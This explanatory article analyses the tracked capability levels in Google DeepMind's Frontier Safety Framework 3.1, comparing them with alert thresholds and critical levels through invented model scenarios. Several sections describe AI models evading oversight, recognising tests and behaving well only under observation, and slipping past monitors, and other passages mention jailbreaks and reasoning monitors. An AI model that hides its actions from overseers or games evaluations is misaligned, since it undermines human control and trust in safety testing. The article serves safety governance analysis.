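# Tracked capability levels: thresholds set below the critical levels in frontier AI safety frameworks

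## Capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

A tracked capability level (TCL) is a threshold in the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules meant to keep its most capable models from contributing to large-scale harm. Without safeguards, a model at a TCL could help cause significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind introduced TCLs on 17 April 2026 and placed them below the older critical capability levels (CCLs), which concern severe harm. The company designed most of the framework's procedures for CCLs and reuses them for TCLs.

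Other developers have similar frameworks, which are published rules for detecting dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models and responding to them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

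### The if-then logic

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, conceded that tighter security and tighter control over a model's abilities may slow innovation and put useful capabilities out of people's reach. A developer that gave every model the heaviest protection would risk these drawbacks even for models that could not cause large-scale harm, while one that waited for evidence of harm would act too late. A capability threshold is a compromise that requires the developer to put certain protections in place before releasing a model that can do a certain dangerous thing.

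For this to work, the developer has to find out about the capability in time. Dragan and colleagues therefore wanted tests frequent enough to detect when a model is approaching a threshold, with a mitigation plan to follow when that happens.

Another advantage of writing the rule down early is that a company settles its obligations before it has a finished product it wants to sell. But it settles them only partly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets the levels in advance but leaves the company free to choose specific mitigations when a model reaches one, because it says it cannot always foresee what will suit models beyond the current frontier.

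These thresholds concern inherent risk, which is the risk a model would pose with no mitigations. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. For example, a model that knows enough to coach someone through making a pathogen, but has been trained to refuse, has high inherent risk, though its residual risk may be low if the refusals are hard to get around. The model would still count as having reached the threshold, however reliably it refuses. This makes sense because someone who steals its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) may be able to remove the refusals.

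A developer can conclude that a release is acceptable by showing either that the model lacks the capability or that the safeguards hold. Under version 3.1, a model below every TCL and CCL counts as an acceptable risk with no further argument, because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question. If tests understate a model's capabilities and place it below these levels, the company never asks whether its safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind tries to guard against this by testing models with the kinds of supporting software and extra computing time that people building on them are likely to add.

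Residual risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as the size of the release, the record of past misuse and what competing models already offer. Google DeepMind reasons that a release adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and worse protected. This is reasonable as a claim about marginal harm, but it can make a company's weak safeguards easier to justify when a competitor's are also weak.

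### Deriving a critical capability level

To set a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths through which a model could cause severe harm. It then defines the CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause harm in those ways.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, gives a short rationale for each capability level. The one for amateur bioterrorism considers an attack by a non-expert using a known biological agent. Many agents that could do significant damage are out of non-experts' reach today because they don't know which ones are dangerous enough or how to get and use them. A language model could supply that knowledge by suggesting plausible attack strategies or giving detailed instructions for developing the agent. A model therefore reaches the threshold when it can significantly enable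 a non-expert to develop known biological threats in a way that could increase their ability to cause severe harm compared with other means.

That path does not require the model to invent a new pathogen or act on its own, so neither ability belongs in the definition. A trained biologist already has the basic knowledge but faces a different obstacle, because very few biological agents can cause exceptionally severe harm. A model that helped discover more of them would remove that obstacle. Version 1.0 therefore had a separate level for a model that could significantly enable someone with a PhD or more to develop novel biological threats.

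The word "minimal" means that the threshold is the lowest level at which the harm becomes possible, so a model that reaches it will not necessarily cause that harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) describes its CCLs as conservative and acknowledges that it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

The method has stayed the same since 2024, but the wording of the levels has changed considerably. For AI research, version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example, and version 2.0 gave a doubling of AI progress over 2020–2024 rates. For cyber attacks, version 2.0 set the threshold at a tenfold or greater cut in the attacker's costs. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) has none of these figures. Its misuse levels refer instead to additional expected harm "at severe scale",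 where expected harm is the size of a harm weighted by its probability. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, presented the new definitions as sharper, meant to identify the threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment. The definitions are sharper about how severe the harm must be but vaguer about what an evaluator would measure, which makes it harder for an outsider to check whether a model has reached a level.

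Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has five critical capability levels (CCLs) in four domains. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Uplift" is the extra ability a model gives a person, compared with having no generative AI. Misalignment is when a model acts against its developers' intentions, and Google DeepMind now treats it together with machine learning research and development (ML R&D).

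| Domain | CCL | What the model does at this level | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | CBRN uplift level 1 | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attack | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
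| AI research and development, with misalignment | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| AI research and development, with misalignment | ML R&D automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that researches better AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | 4 |

Only two of the four domains have a TCL as well: CBRN weapons, and AI research and development with misalignment.

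The security levels in the last column grade how well a developer protects a model's weights against theft or tampering. They follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, except for 2+, which is Google DeepMind's own and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2. The company does not consider a higher level automatically better, because it holds back innovation more. For CBRN weapons it recommends only 2+, arguing that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of the most sophisticated thefts. For full automation of AI research it recommends level 4, but insists that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

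In the framework, an early warning evaluation is a test of a dangerous capability that Google DeepMind uses to judge how close a model is to a TCL or CCL. A safety case is a structured argument, which others can assess, that the severe risks tied to a CCL have fallen to an acceptable level.

### When safeguards begin, from version 1.0 to version 3.1

Under version 1.0 of its framework, published on 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. (Effective compute combines model size, amount of training data, algorithmic progress and computing power. A sixfold rise corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.) The company planned to set the tests so that a model would pass them while still more than one such interval short of a CCL. A pass was a warning sign, and the company would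 respond by drawing up a plan. If suitable mitigations were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, so that no model reached a CCL without those mitigations.

The response required when a model reached a critical capability level (CCL) was fairly strict but unfinished. Google DeepMind had defined five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but had not yet decided which levels each CCL required. Only the top two deployment levels included a safety case.

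Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 4 February 2025, added a recommended security level for each misuse critical capability level (CCL). It named the warning point below a CCL the "alert threshold" and made reaching it the trigger for the response plan. It also required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model at any misuse CCL. Google DeepMind (2025) explained at the launch that it had extended this procedure to every such level because all critical capabilities warrant this thorough a process. Other parts of the framework became looser, with "regularly" replacing the sixfold and three-month evaluation intervals, and the response plan now saying only that it "may involve" a hold where mitigations were insufficient.

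Version 3.0, released on 22 September 2025, required safeguards earlier for models that had reached a CCL. Version 2.0 had required a safety case before general availability, meaning public release without significant restrictions on users or uses. Version 3.0 required it before any external deployment and, for the AI research CCLs, before large-scale deployment inside Google as well. Flynn and colleagues justified the internal rule on the grounds that models that good at AI research are likely to be used in the company's own development process, where a misaligned one could do damage without ever reaching a customer. Version 3.0 also dropped the passage about putting development on hold, but kept requirements that had to be met before deployment and security requirements for the weights.

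Version 3.0 stated that if a model had reached no CCL, Google DeepMind would deem its level of severe risk acceptable for further development and deployment. A footnote added that the company applies safety and security measures for a range of risks throughout a model's life. But the framework required the company to show that its safeguards were adequate only where the potential harm was severe. If a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack well short of that scale, Google DeepMind might have trained it to refuse and might have monitored for misuse, but version 3.0 did not require the company to assess that risk or have anyone approve the risk that remained. An alert threshold would not have helped much, since its purpose is to show how close a model is to the CCL.

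The TCLs were meant to fill this gap. A member of the team at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, likewise observed in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that earlier versions tied mitigation requirements primarily to the CCLs, and called the new lower thresholds good practice that other companies should consider. In a brief note added in April 2026 to the post by Flynn and colleagues, Google DeepMind described TCLs as a way to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

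For misalignment, versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included levels for a model's ability to use reasoning to get around human control. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind called these levels illustrative and set no conditions for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, it turned part of this exploratory work into a tracked capability level (TCL) with such conditions.

Since version 3.1, formal assessment of residual risk has begun at the level of significant harm in the two domains that have a TCL. The company promises to scale this process to the lower stakes, and it asks for a safety case only at a CCL. Its rule for internal use now covers high-risk deployment, such as automating AI research, rather than large-scale deployment.

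Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has no tracked capability level (TCL) for cyber attacks, which is odd because one might have restored a level dropped from an earlier version. Version 2.0 had a cyber level for models that could drastically cut the cost of attacking organisations with limited security. Google DeepMind noted that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, but that automation would make them much cheaper. Version 3.0 dropped that level and kept only the one for high-impact attacks. The company says it may add TCLs for further risks as its threat modelling develops.

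Version 3.1 was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list in late September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The following month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included separate TCL and CCL assessments for both CBRN weapons and loss of control.

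## How tracked levels differ from alert thresholds and critical levels

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind compares a model with alert thresholds, tracked capability levels (TCLs) and critical capability levels (CCLs). The glossary's definitions of a TCL and a CCL both concern the heightened risk of harm that the present model may pose without safeguards, whether through its own actions or through people's use of it. The definitions differ only in the size of that harm.

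An alert threshold is a marker that the company sets slightly below a CCL. When a model crosses it, capabilities are improving fast enough that a model may reach the CCL in the foreseeable future, perhaps before the next critical capability assessment (the full assessment of a model against the TCLs and CCLs, built on early warning evaluations and other evidence). The definition is based on how soon a model might reach the CCL, not on how much harm it could do, so a model that crosses an alert threshold could already be fairly dangerous or hardly dangerous at all.

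Google DeepMind does not describe how it derives TCLs, saying only that they capture significant risks that may appear at a lower capability threshold. Presumably it uses the same reasoning as for CCLs but starts from a smaller harm.

### Why an alert threshold can move

The faster models improve, the lower the alert threshold should be. Suppose a CCL corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, models gain two points a month, and full assessments are six months apart. A model that scores 68 today could have a successor at 80 by the next assessment, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 68. If models gain four points a month instead, the threshold should be no higher than 56.

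The CCL stays at 80 throughout, because that is still the score at which severe harm becomes possible. A TCL at 60 would stay put as well. The alert threshold started above this TCL and ended up below it, so the order of the two is not fixed. (No real CCL corresponds to a single test score, and how far below a CCL the alert threshold should sit is a hard question in its own right.)

The six months are also a simplification, because Google DeepMind sets no calendar for full assessments in version 3.1. It does a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It assesses a later version of the model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. To check this, the company looks at factors such as the new version's size and general benchmark scores,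 and may run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations. The alert threshold therefore has to leave room for however much a model improves between full assessments, which nobody knows in advance.

Google DeepMind has also loosened its definition of an alert threshold. In version 2.0, the threshold was a score on a set of early warning evaluations. Version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), kept that definition except for AI research, where the company could use information about its own progress instead of test scores. Under version 3.1, any alert threshold may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments and other information. That makes sense, since a test can miss things that an expert would notice, but it also means that outsiders may not be able to tell from a published test score whether a model crossed the threshold.

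Version 3.1 lets the company move an alert threshold in two situations. The first is when the rate of progress suggests that the gap below the CCL is no longer wide enough, which would mean lowering the threshold. The second is when a model has crossed the threshold but the company concludes that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, which would probably mean raising it. Version 3.0 suggested adding further capability assessments when a model was still quite distant from a CCL.

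A company can reasonably reset an alert threshold after a false alarm, but it also decides whether the alarm was false, and it benefits from a higher threshold. Version 3.1 doesn't require it to publish the new threshold.

TCLs and CCLs can change too, but only through a revision of the framework. Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year, and its corporate governance bodies review any updated version. The company publishes each version, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. Nothing in the framework suggests moving a TCL or CCL because a particular model has reached it.

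| Trigger | What it marks | What reaching it implies about present risk | What it sets off | Can the company re-set it after reviewing a model? | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | A capability for significant but not severe harm | Without mitigations, the model may already pose a heightened risk of significant harm | An assessment of residual risk and a decision on whether to accept it, in proportion to the stakes | No, only by revising the framework | CBRN weapons; AI research and development with misalignment |
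| Alert threshold | Closeness to a CCL, given the speed of progress | Nothing definite, though severe harm may become possible soon | A closer analysis of the risk and of the distance to the CCL, then a response plan | Yes, if risks remain acceptable and the CCL is still distant | All four, for CCLs only |
| CCL | A capability for severe harm | Without mitigations, the model may already pose a heightened risk of severe harm | An assessment of residual risk with a safety case, and security for the weights at the recommended level or another that the company judges adequate | No, only by revising the framework | All four |

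Version 3.1 defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so TCLs have none. Early warning evaluations may show that a model is close to a TCL, and the company intends to apply some mitigations before models reach these levels, where appropriate. But no marker below the TCL requires the company to draw up a response plan, so the TCL is the first formal trigger for responding to risks of significant harm.

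A statement that a model is near a TCL is harder to interpret than one about a CCL, because a CCL's alert threshold gives "approaching" a fairly definite meaning, while a TCL has no defined point at which a model begins to approach it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind used the word for both kinds of level in one sentence of the summary of its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The company wrote that it could not rule out that the unmitigated model was "approaching" the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quoted the summary and called the layout of the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

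### Three models, three triggers

Suppose Google DeepMind trains a family of models called A, B and C, each more capable than the one before.

Model A can give someone with modest resources real help towards a chemical attack that might injure people in one building, but it adds little for anyone seeking to cause much larger harm. The company judges the possible harm to be significant but not severe, which is its own judgement because the framework gives no casualty figure or other measure to separate the two. Model A has therefore reached the CBRN TCL, but its results are well short of the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL. The company doesn't need a response plan for severe harm, but before releasing Model A outside Google, it must decide whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

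Model B is much better at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and it crosses the alert threshold for the cyber CCL. The company now has to work out how far the model is from the CCL and plan its response. But Version 3.1 has no cyber TCL, so Model B has reached no capability level in that domain, and the framework doesn't require a finding that the remaining cyber risk is acceptable before release. Model B might already help a small gang shut down a local hospital's computers. If the company regards that as less than severe harm, no level in the framework covers it. Model B can also do everything Model A could do with chemicals, so the CBRN TCL still applies.

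Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card (a short public document about a model's abilities and limits), reports that the model reached the alert threshold for the cyber CCL but not the CCL, the same position as Model B on cyber attacks. The company released it with updated safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks and CBRN weapons, so it had protections despite the lack of a TCL.

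Once Model C reaches the cyber CCL, Google DeepMind needs a safety case and the approval of the responsible governance body before an external release. It must also protect the weights at security level 2+ or be able to explain why another level is adequate. If Model C poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with government authorities. It makes no such commitment for a model that has reached only a TCL or an alert threshold.

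The warning from Model B gives the company time to prepare safeguards for Model C. If Model C had jumped from below the alert threshold past the CCL, the company would have had to start designing safeguards when the model was already finished and awaiting release.

### Whether a tracked level is an early warning

TCLs can look like an early-warning layer because they sit below the CCLs and were added later. The company's use of the term "early warning evaluations" for the tests that measure closeness to a TCL adds to this impression.

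In its note on the post by Flynn and colleagues, the company says TCLs are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner, which is a slightly different purpose. A warning about severe harm would be a useful by-product, but the company doesn't promise one in the note.

The GovAI researcher's post, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, makes a similar distinction. A footnote describes alert thresholds as early warning indicators that a model may be approaching a CCL, and TCLs as substantive capability thresholds below the CCLs. The post also calls TCLs an "earlier layer of risk management", which is consistent with the footnote if "earlier" refers to the point at which the company starts managing risk. A company can start sooner because a smaller harm is worth managing for its own sake.

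A thought experiment suggests that a TCL is a threshold in its own right. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, alert thresholds would lose their purpose, because no later model would reach the CCL. But a model at a TCL would be as dangerous as before, and the company would still have to decide whether its safeguards were good enough.

When a model crosses a TCL, it is irrelevant whether the CCL is still years away, because the model may already be able to contribute to significant harm. Showing that the CCL is years away would be a good response to crossing an alert threshold, which only warns about severe harm.

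A threshold can still give warning of something worse, and the CBRN TCL is the better candidate for this. The CBRN TCL and CCL both cover the same kind of help to people with low to medium resources. The TCL refers to a "material risk" of attacks and the CCL to "additional expected harm", but they differ mainly in how severe the attacks could be. A model that can help with a very destructive attack can usually help with a lesser one, so improving models will probably reach the TCL first.

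How much notice a TCL gives depends on the speed of progress. In the invented example, a TCL at 60 gives ten months' notice of a CCL at 80 when models gain two points a month, but only five when they gain four. The company could lower an alert threshold to preserve six months' notice, but it has no reason to lower the TCL, since faster progress doesn't change how much capability a given harm requires.

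In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL, but the company ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the CBRN TCL. The three markers therefore can't lie on a single scale with the alert threshold just below the CCL and the TCL further down, because a model that reached the alert threshold would already have passed the TCL.

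The model card doesn't explain the result. The alert threshold may now sit below the TCL, as in the invented example after progress doubled. The company may also have used different standards of evidence. It declared the alert because some of the experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. It decided that the model was below the CCL because average results were modest and the experts had to steer the model towards certain details. A few strong results may therefore be enough for an alert, while a TCL or CCL may require more consistent performance. The company may also test the TCL and the CCL on different kinds of attack, and a model could be more capable at one kind than the other.

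Whichever explanation is right, the TCL gave no advance warning in this case. The company had a signal about severe harm from a model that, by its own assessment, did not yet meet the threshold for significant harm. The CBRN TCL should serve as an early-warning layer for its CCL, but it would be unwise to assume that models will always reach the TCL first.

The description fits the TCL for stealth and situational awareness much less well. Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to discover and use relevant facts about its own deployment. A model reaches this TCL when it has enough of both that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company calls this a tiered approach, with the TCL as a baseline above which misalignment risks may begin and the CCLs in the same domain as higher capability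 levels. But those CCLs concern accelerating and automating AI research, and skill at AI research is not a more advanced form of skill at evading oversight.

A model could in principle reach either the TCL or a CCL first. One model might recognise when people are testing it and be able to slip past a simple monitor, but be unable to run a useful experiment. It would have reached the TCL but might be nowhere near the CCLs. Another might be able to do all the work of a research team at a similar cost, but leave a plain record of everything it does and fail whenever testers ask it to evade a monitor. It would have reached the CCL for automation but not the TCL. The second case is perhaps less likely, because a model that can do the work of Google's AI researchers will probably understand a good deal about how the company oversees its models.

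The CCL for acceleration is easier to reach without stealth, because it depends on how Google uses the model as well as on what the model can do. Google expects a speed-up of AI research to come from systems of models built into its researchers' workflows. A collection of transparent and fairly narrow tools might be enough to reach the CCL.

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind defined an exploratory CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 in almost the same words as the stealth TCL. That CCL had a more natural counterpart in Level 2, which described a model with so much stealth and situational awareness that the company could not detect or rule out a serious loss of control, even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Level 1 would have been an early warning of Level 2 in the ordinary sense, because Level 2 required more of the same abilities.

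Version 3.1 turned Level 1 into the TCL and dropped Level 2. A model that kept getting better at evading oversight but remained poor at AI research would now reach the TCL and have no higher level to reach. The change also moved this capability from an illustrative list of levels for severe harm to a level for significant harm. The size of the harm is supposed to separate a TCL from a CCL, but here the company changed its view of which kind of level the capability belongs to while barely changing the capability's definition.

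There are still reasons to keep stealth and AI research in one domain. The GovAI researcher presumes that Google DeepMind merged them because the two risks have similar threat models and call for similar mitigations. A model that does much of a company's AI research is more worrying if it can also hide what it is doing. So when a model reaches the stealth TCL, the company learns something about how dangerous a model at one of the research CCLs would be, but very little about when such a model will arrive.

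The stealth TCL does resemble a warning in another respect. Its definition requires only that the company "cannot rule out" a significant loss of human control, so a model can reach it simply because the evidence is too weak to show otherwise. Better tests could then put the same model back below the level. This is closer to how an alert threshold works, but the warning concerns the model's ability to escape human control and doesn't directly concern its progress towards automating AI research.

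## What happens when a model reaches a tracked level

A model that reaches a tracked capability level (TCL) can still be released, but Google DeepMind must first decide whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable and approve that decision internally. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework divides this process into five steps: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance determination. A model below every TCL and critical capability level (CCL) needs only the first two steps, because the company then treats its risk as acceptable.

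### From scenarios to tests

The company identifies most risks before a particular model exists. It draws a wide range of risks from its own lists, its staff's expertise and outside research, then considers which could lead to significant or severe harm. It has chosen four domains so far and written specific scenarios for each. A CBRN scenario might follow someone with a small budget who wants to make a known toxic chemical, from choosing the agent to releasing it.

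These scenarios determine what the company tests later. If a danger appears in none of them, the company doesn't test for it, so a mistake at this step is hard to correct afterward. The company says it keeps looking for new domains, and its monitoring of released models could also reveal an unforeseen danger.

The inherent risk assessment covers what the model could do without safeguards. Early warning evaluations give the most direct evidence, and the company may add outside evaluations and lessons from monitoring earlier models. The company does the full assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. This timing suits misuse risks, because outsiders can't misuse the model before they have access to it.

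This timing works less well for misalignment, since a misaligned model could do damage inside Google before release. Version 3.1 therefore also requires approval before high-risk internal deployment of a model at the stealth TCL. But Google DeepMind can apply this rule only if it knows that the model has reached the TCL, and the framework doesn't require a full assessment before internal use. The company says it runs its risk process on various versions throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well find out in time, but the framework doesn't oblige it to.

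For later versions of a model, Google DeepMind begins with a lighter check called a material capability change assessment. Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so the check mostly concerns changes from post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and improves particular skills. The company usually does the check when a round of post-training ends. It looks at the version's size, its benchmark scores, where it came from and what kinds of input and output it handles, and it may add some automated tests of dangerous capabilities.

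A gain leads to a full assessment only if it could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk, so the same gain can matter for one model and not for another. An improvement in chemistry wouldn't change much for a model far below the CBRN TCL, but it could cause a model that had narrowly missed the TCL to reach it.

The company compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may not be the last one it released. Otherwise, several updates could together take the model past a TCL even though each looked too small to matter.

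In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a full assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it placed below every TCL and CCL. It used the lighter check for the next model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The September model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), reported no meaningful new capabilities or material gains over 3.7 Flash in the framework's domains, so the company relied on the earlier results and concluded that 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach any level.

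In the same card, the company reports better performance in software engineering, a skill closely related to finding flaws in software, and 3.7 Flash had already crossed the alert threshold for the cyber CCL. Both statements may be true, since a model can get better at ordinary programming without getting better at attacks. But the card includes no results from the lighter check, so readers can't verify the company's account.

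Google DeepMind had an easier case before TCLs existed. In its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, it accepted the model based on the results in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL, and Gemini 3 Flash was less capable. A weaker model probably has no dangerous ability that a stronger related model lacks. For 3.8 Flash, the company had to draw conclusions about an improved model from its predecessor's results, which is less reliable.

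The lighter check also covers only capabilities, so it would miss a new version that had the same abilities but refused fewer harmful requests. Google DeepMind reported that 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash on an automated test of its safety policies across several languages, although reviewers found that the failures were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Under the framework, a change like this doesn't matter for a model below every level, but it could at a TCL, where the company's decision depends partly on the safeguards. Monitoring after release may lead the company to revise that decision, but version 3.1 has no equivalent check for weakened safeguards.

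A footnote in version 3.1 lets the company skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers. The responsible governance function must first judge that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. This exemption is reasonable for early testing, but the glossary defines low-risk deployments as small, private releases to particular groups, and a release's risk depends on more than its size.

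Google's first release of Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, shows why. According to The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's advanced abilities in that field. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that trusted defenders would get the model without cyber guardrails. The people in a small release may therefore have the version with the fewest safeguards, and the risk depends largely on how carefully the company chooses them. Google DeepMind published a full assessment of Argon, and neither news report suggests that the company used the exemption.

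### Safeguards and the risk that remains

In practice, a company alternates between risk mitigation and residual risk assessment, although they are formally separate steps. It builds safeguards, tests how well they work and improves them until it considers the remaining risk low enough.

To limit misuse, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, suspend accounts, verify users' identities and pay people who report weaknesses. It can also look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and fix the weaknesses they exploit. Possible measures for the stealth TCL include limiting the model's access, auditing it and monitoring its actions. For Argon, Zvi lists classifiers that run while people use the model, monitors that read its written reasoning, and action against accounts after release. He wanted more detail, but Google withheld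 it as a trade secret.

The company estimates the remaining risk by trying to break its own safeguards, using automated tests and red teams (people who try to make the model misbehave). A high refusal rate isn't enough by itself, because an attacker needs only one reliable way around the safeguards. The company may also consider the size of the release, the record of past misuse, and whether the model might become more capable later.

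### What "proportionate" means

Google DeepMind promises to apply its mitigation and acceptance process to TCLs "proportionately". It doesn't define the word beyond noting that mitigations should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

Expected impact is roughly the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that a severe attack would do a hundred times as much damage as a significant one, and that equally many people would attempt each. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts at the significant attack could then fail only once in 100,000 attempts at the severe one for the expected harm to be the same. Google DeepMind publishes no such calculation, and it would struggle to estimate the numbers. The duties give a better idea of what it means by "proportionate".

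| Duty | At a TCL | At a CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployment | Yes, in proportion to significant harm | Yes, in proportion to severe harm |
| Residual risk assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | No | Yes |
| Internal approval before external deployment | Yes | Yes, including approval of the safety case |
| Internal approval before high-risk internal deployment | For the stealth TCL only | For the AI research CCLs only |
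| Security for the weights | A level that the company judges adequate | The recommended level (2+, 3 or 4), or another that the company judges adequate |
| Review after release | The company may update its assessment and safeguards | The same, and material changes to the safety case go back to the governance function |
| Informing governments | No stated aim | The company aims to share relevant information about an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

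The biggest difference is the safety case, in which the company has to connect its test results in one argument. This makes gaps easier to find than in a residual risk assessment, which can be a collection of test results with a judgement at the end.

The difference in security between TCLs and CCLs is smaller than it looks. At either kind of level, the company can argue that its existing measures are enough, that it protects the model as well as others protect similar ones, or that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. But there is a published security recommendation for CCLs and none for TCLs, so readers can compare the company's argument with a published standard only at a CCL.

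When a model reaches either kind of level, the company can keep training it before the deployment safeguards are finished, as long as it judges that the weights are secure enough.

### The separate test for misalignment

A model at the stealth TCL can pass its acceptance test in two ways. The company may find that safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, as it would for CBRN weapons. Or it may judge that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities it would need to pose a material risk of such harm. A propensity is something a model tends to do, rather than something it can do. For example, a model might be able to hide its actions from an overseer but never show any sign of trying.

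The CBRN TCL has no such alternative, because the harmful intentions come from users, and a company can't assume that everyone who uses a public model means well. The AI research CCLs don't have one either. Google DeepMind may consider a model's propensities at those levels, but under version 3.1, good propensities are not sufficient without adequate safeguards.

The alternative makes sense in principle, since an ability that a model never uses for harm does no harm, but good evidence is hard to get. A company learns about a model's propensities largely by watching how it behaves in tests, and a model at this TCL is good at working out its own situation. It may recognise a test and behave well for that reason, so good behaviour in tests is least reliable as evidence about the models whose propensities most need to be judged. Google DeepMind found that even Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did not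 reach the TCL, could tell when it was in a testing environment.

"Very unlikely" is a demanding standard if the company takes it seriously. The company could support its judgement with evidence from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Once a model has reached the TCL, the company also repeats its misalignment assessments periodically, so it could later correct a mistaken judgement.

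### One model, two reviews

Suppose Google DeepMind plans to release a new model, Model D, to the public. Testers using a version without safeguards find that it can guide a person with modest resources through a chemical attack on a single building. In the biological scenarios, it makes mistakes that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The company concludes that Model D has reached the CBRN TCL but not the CCL.

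The file for this review would start with the scenarios, the test results and the reasons for placing the model between the two levels. It would then describe the safeguards and the attempts to break them. If red teams got useful chemical guidance in 4 of 400 attempts, for example, and each success took a specialist several hours, the company might argue that most people in its scenario lack that skill, that few users of earlier models tried anything similar, and that any resulting attacks would do limited harm. A short section would explain why the current security for the model's weights is adequate. The release would then need only the governance function's approval.

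A year later, further post-training has made Model D much better at biology. The lighter check detects the gain, and the company can no longer confirm that the model is below the CCL, so it repeats the full assessment. This time the model identifies and corrects a novice's mistakes at every stage of a biological scenario that could end in severe harm, which means it has reached the CCL.

The second file would contain an updated version of everything in the first, because the TCL still applies to the chemical attack, plus a safety case. Version 3.1 doesn't prescribe a layout for the safety case, but its main claim might be that a public release adds only an acceptable amount of severe risk. To support that claim, the company might argue that its safeguards cover every stage of the biological scenario, that getting around them takes more skill than the likely attackers have, and that it would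 notice repeated attempts and close the account in time. Each of these claims needs evidence. The case should also state its assumptions, such as that attackers don't pool what they learn from many separate accounts.

Suppose the red teams again succeed in 4 of 400 attempts, this time at getting biological guidance. That result was acceptable a year earlier but may not be now, because each failure could contribute to a much larger attack, even though the safeguards work as well as before. The company would then have to strengthen the safeguards or release the model to fewer people.

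The second file would also cover security level 2+. The company might describe its background checks for staff with sensitive access, its insider-threat teams and its round-the-clock incident response, or explain why a different level is adequate.

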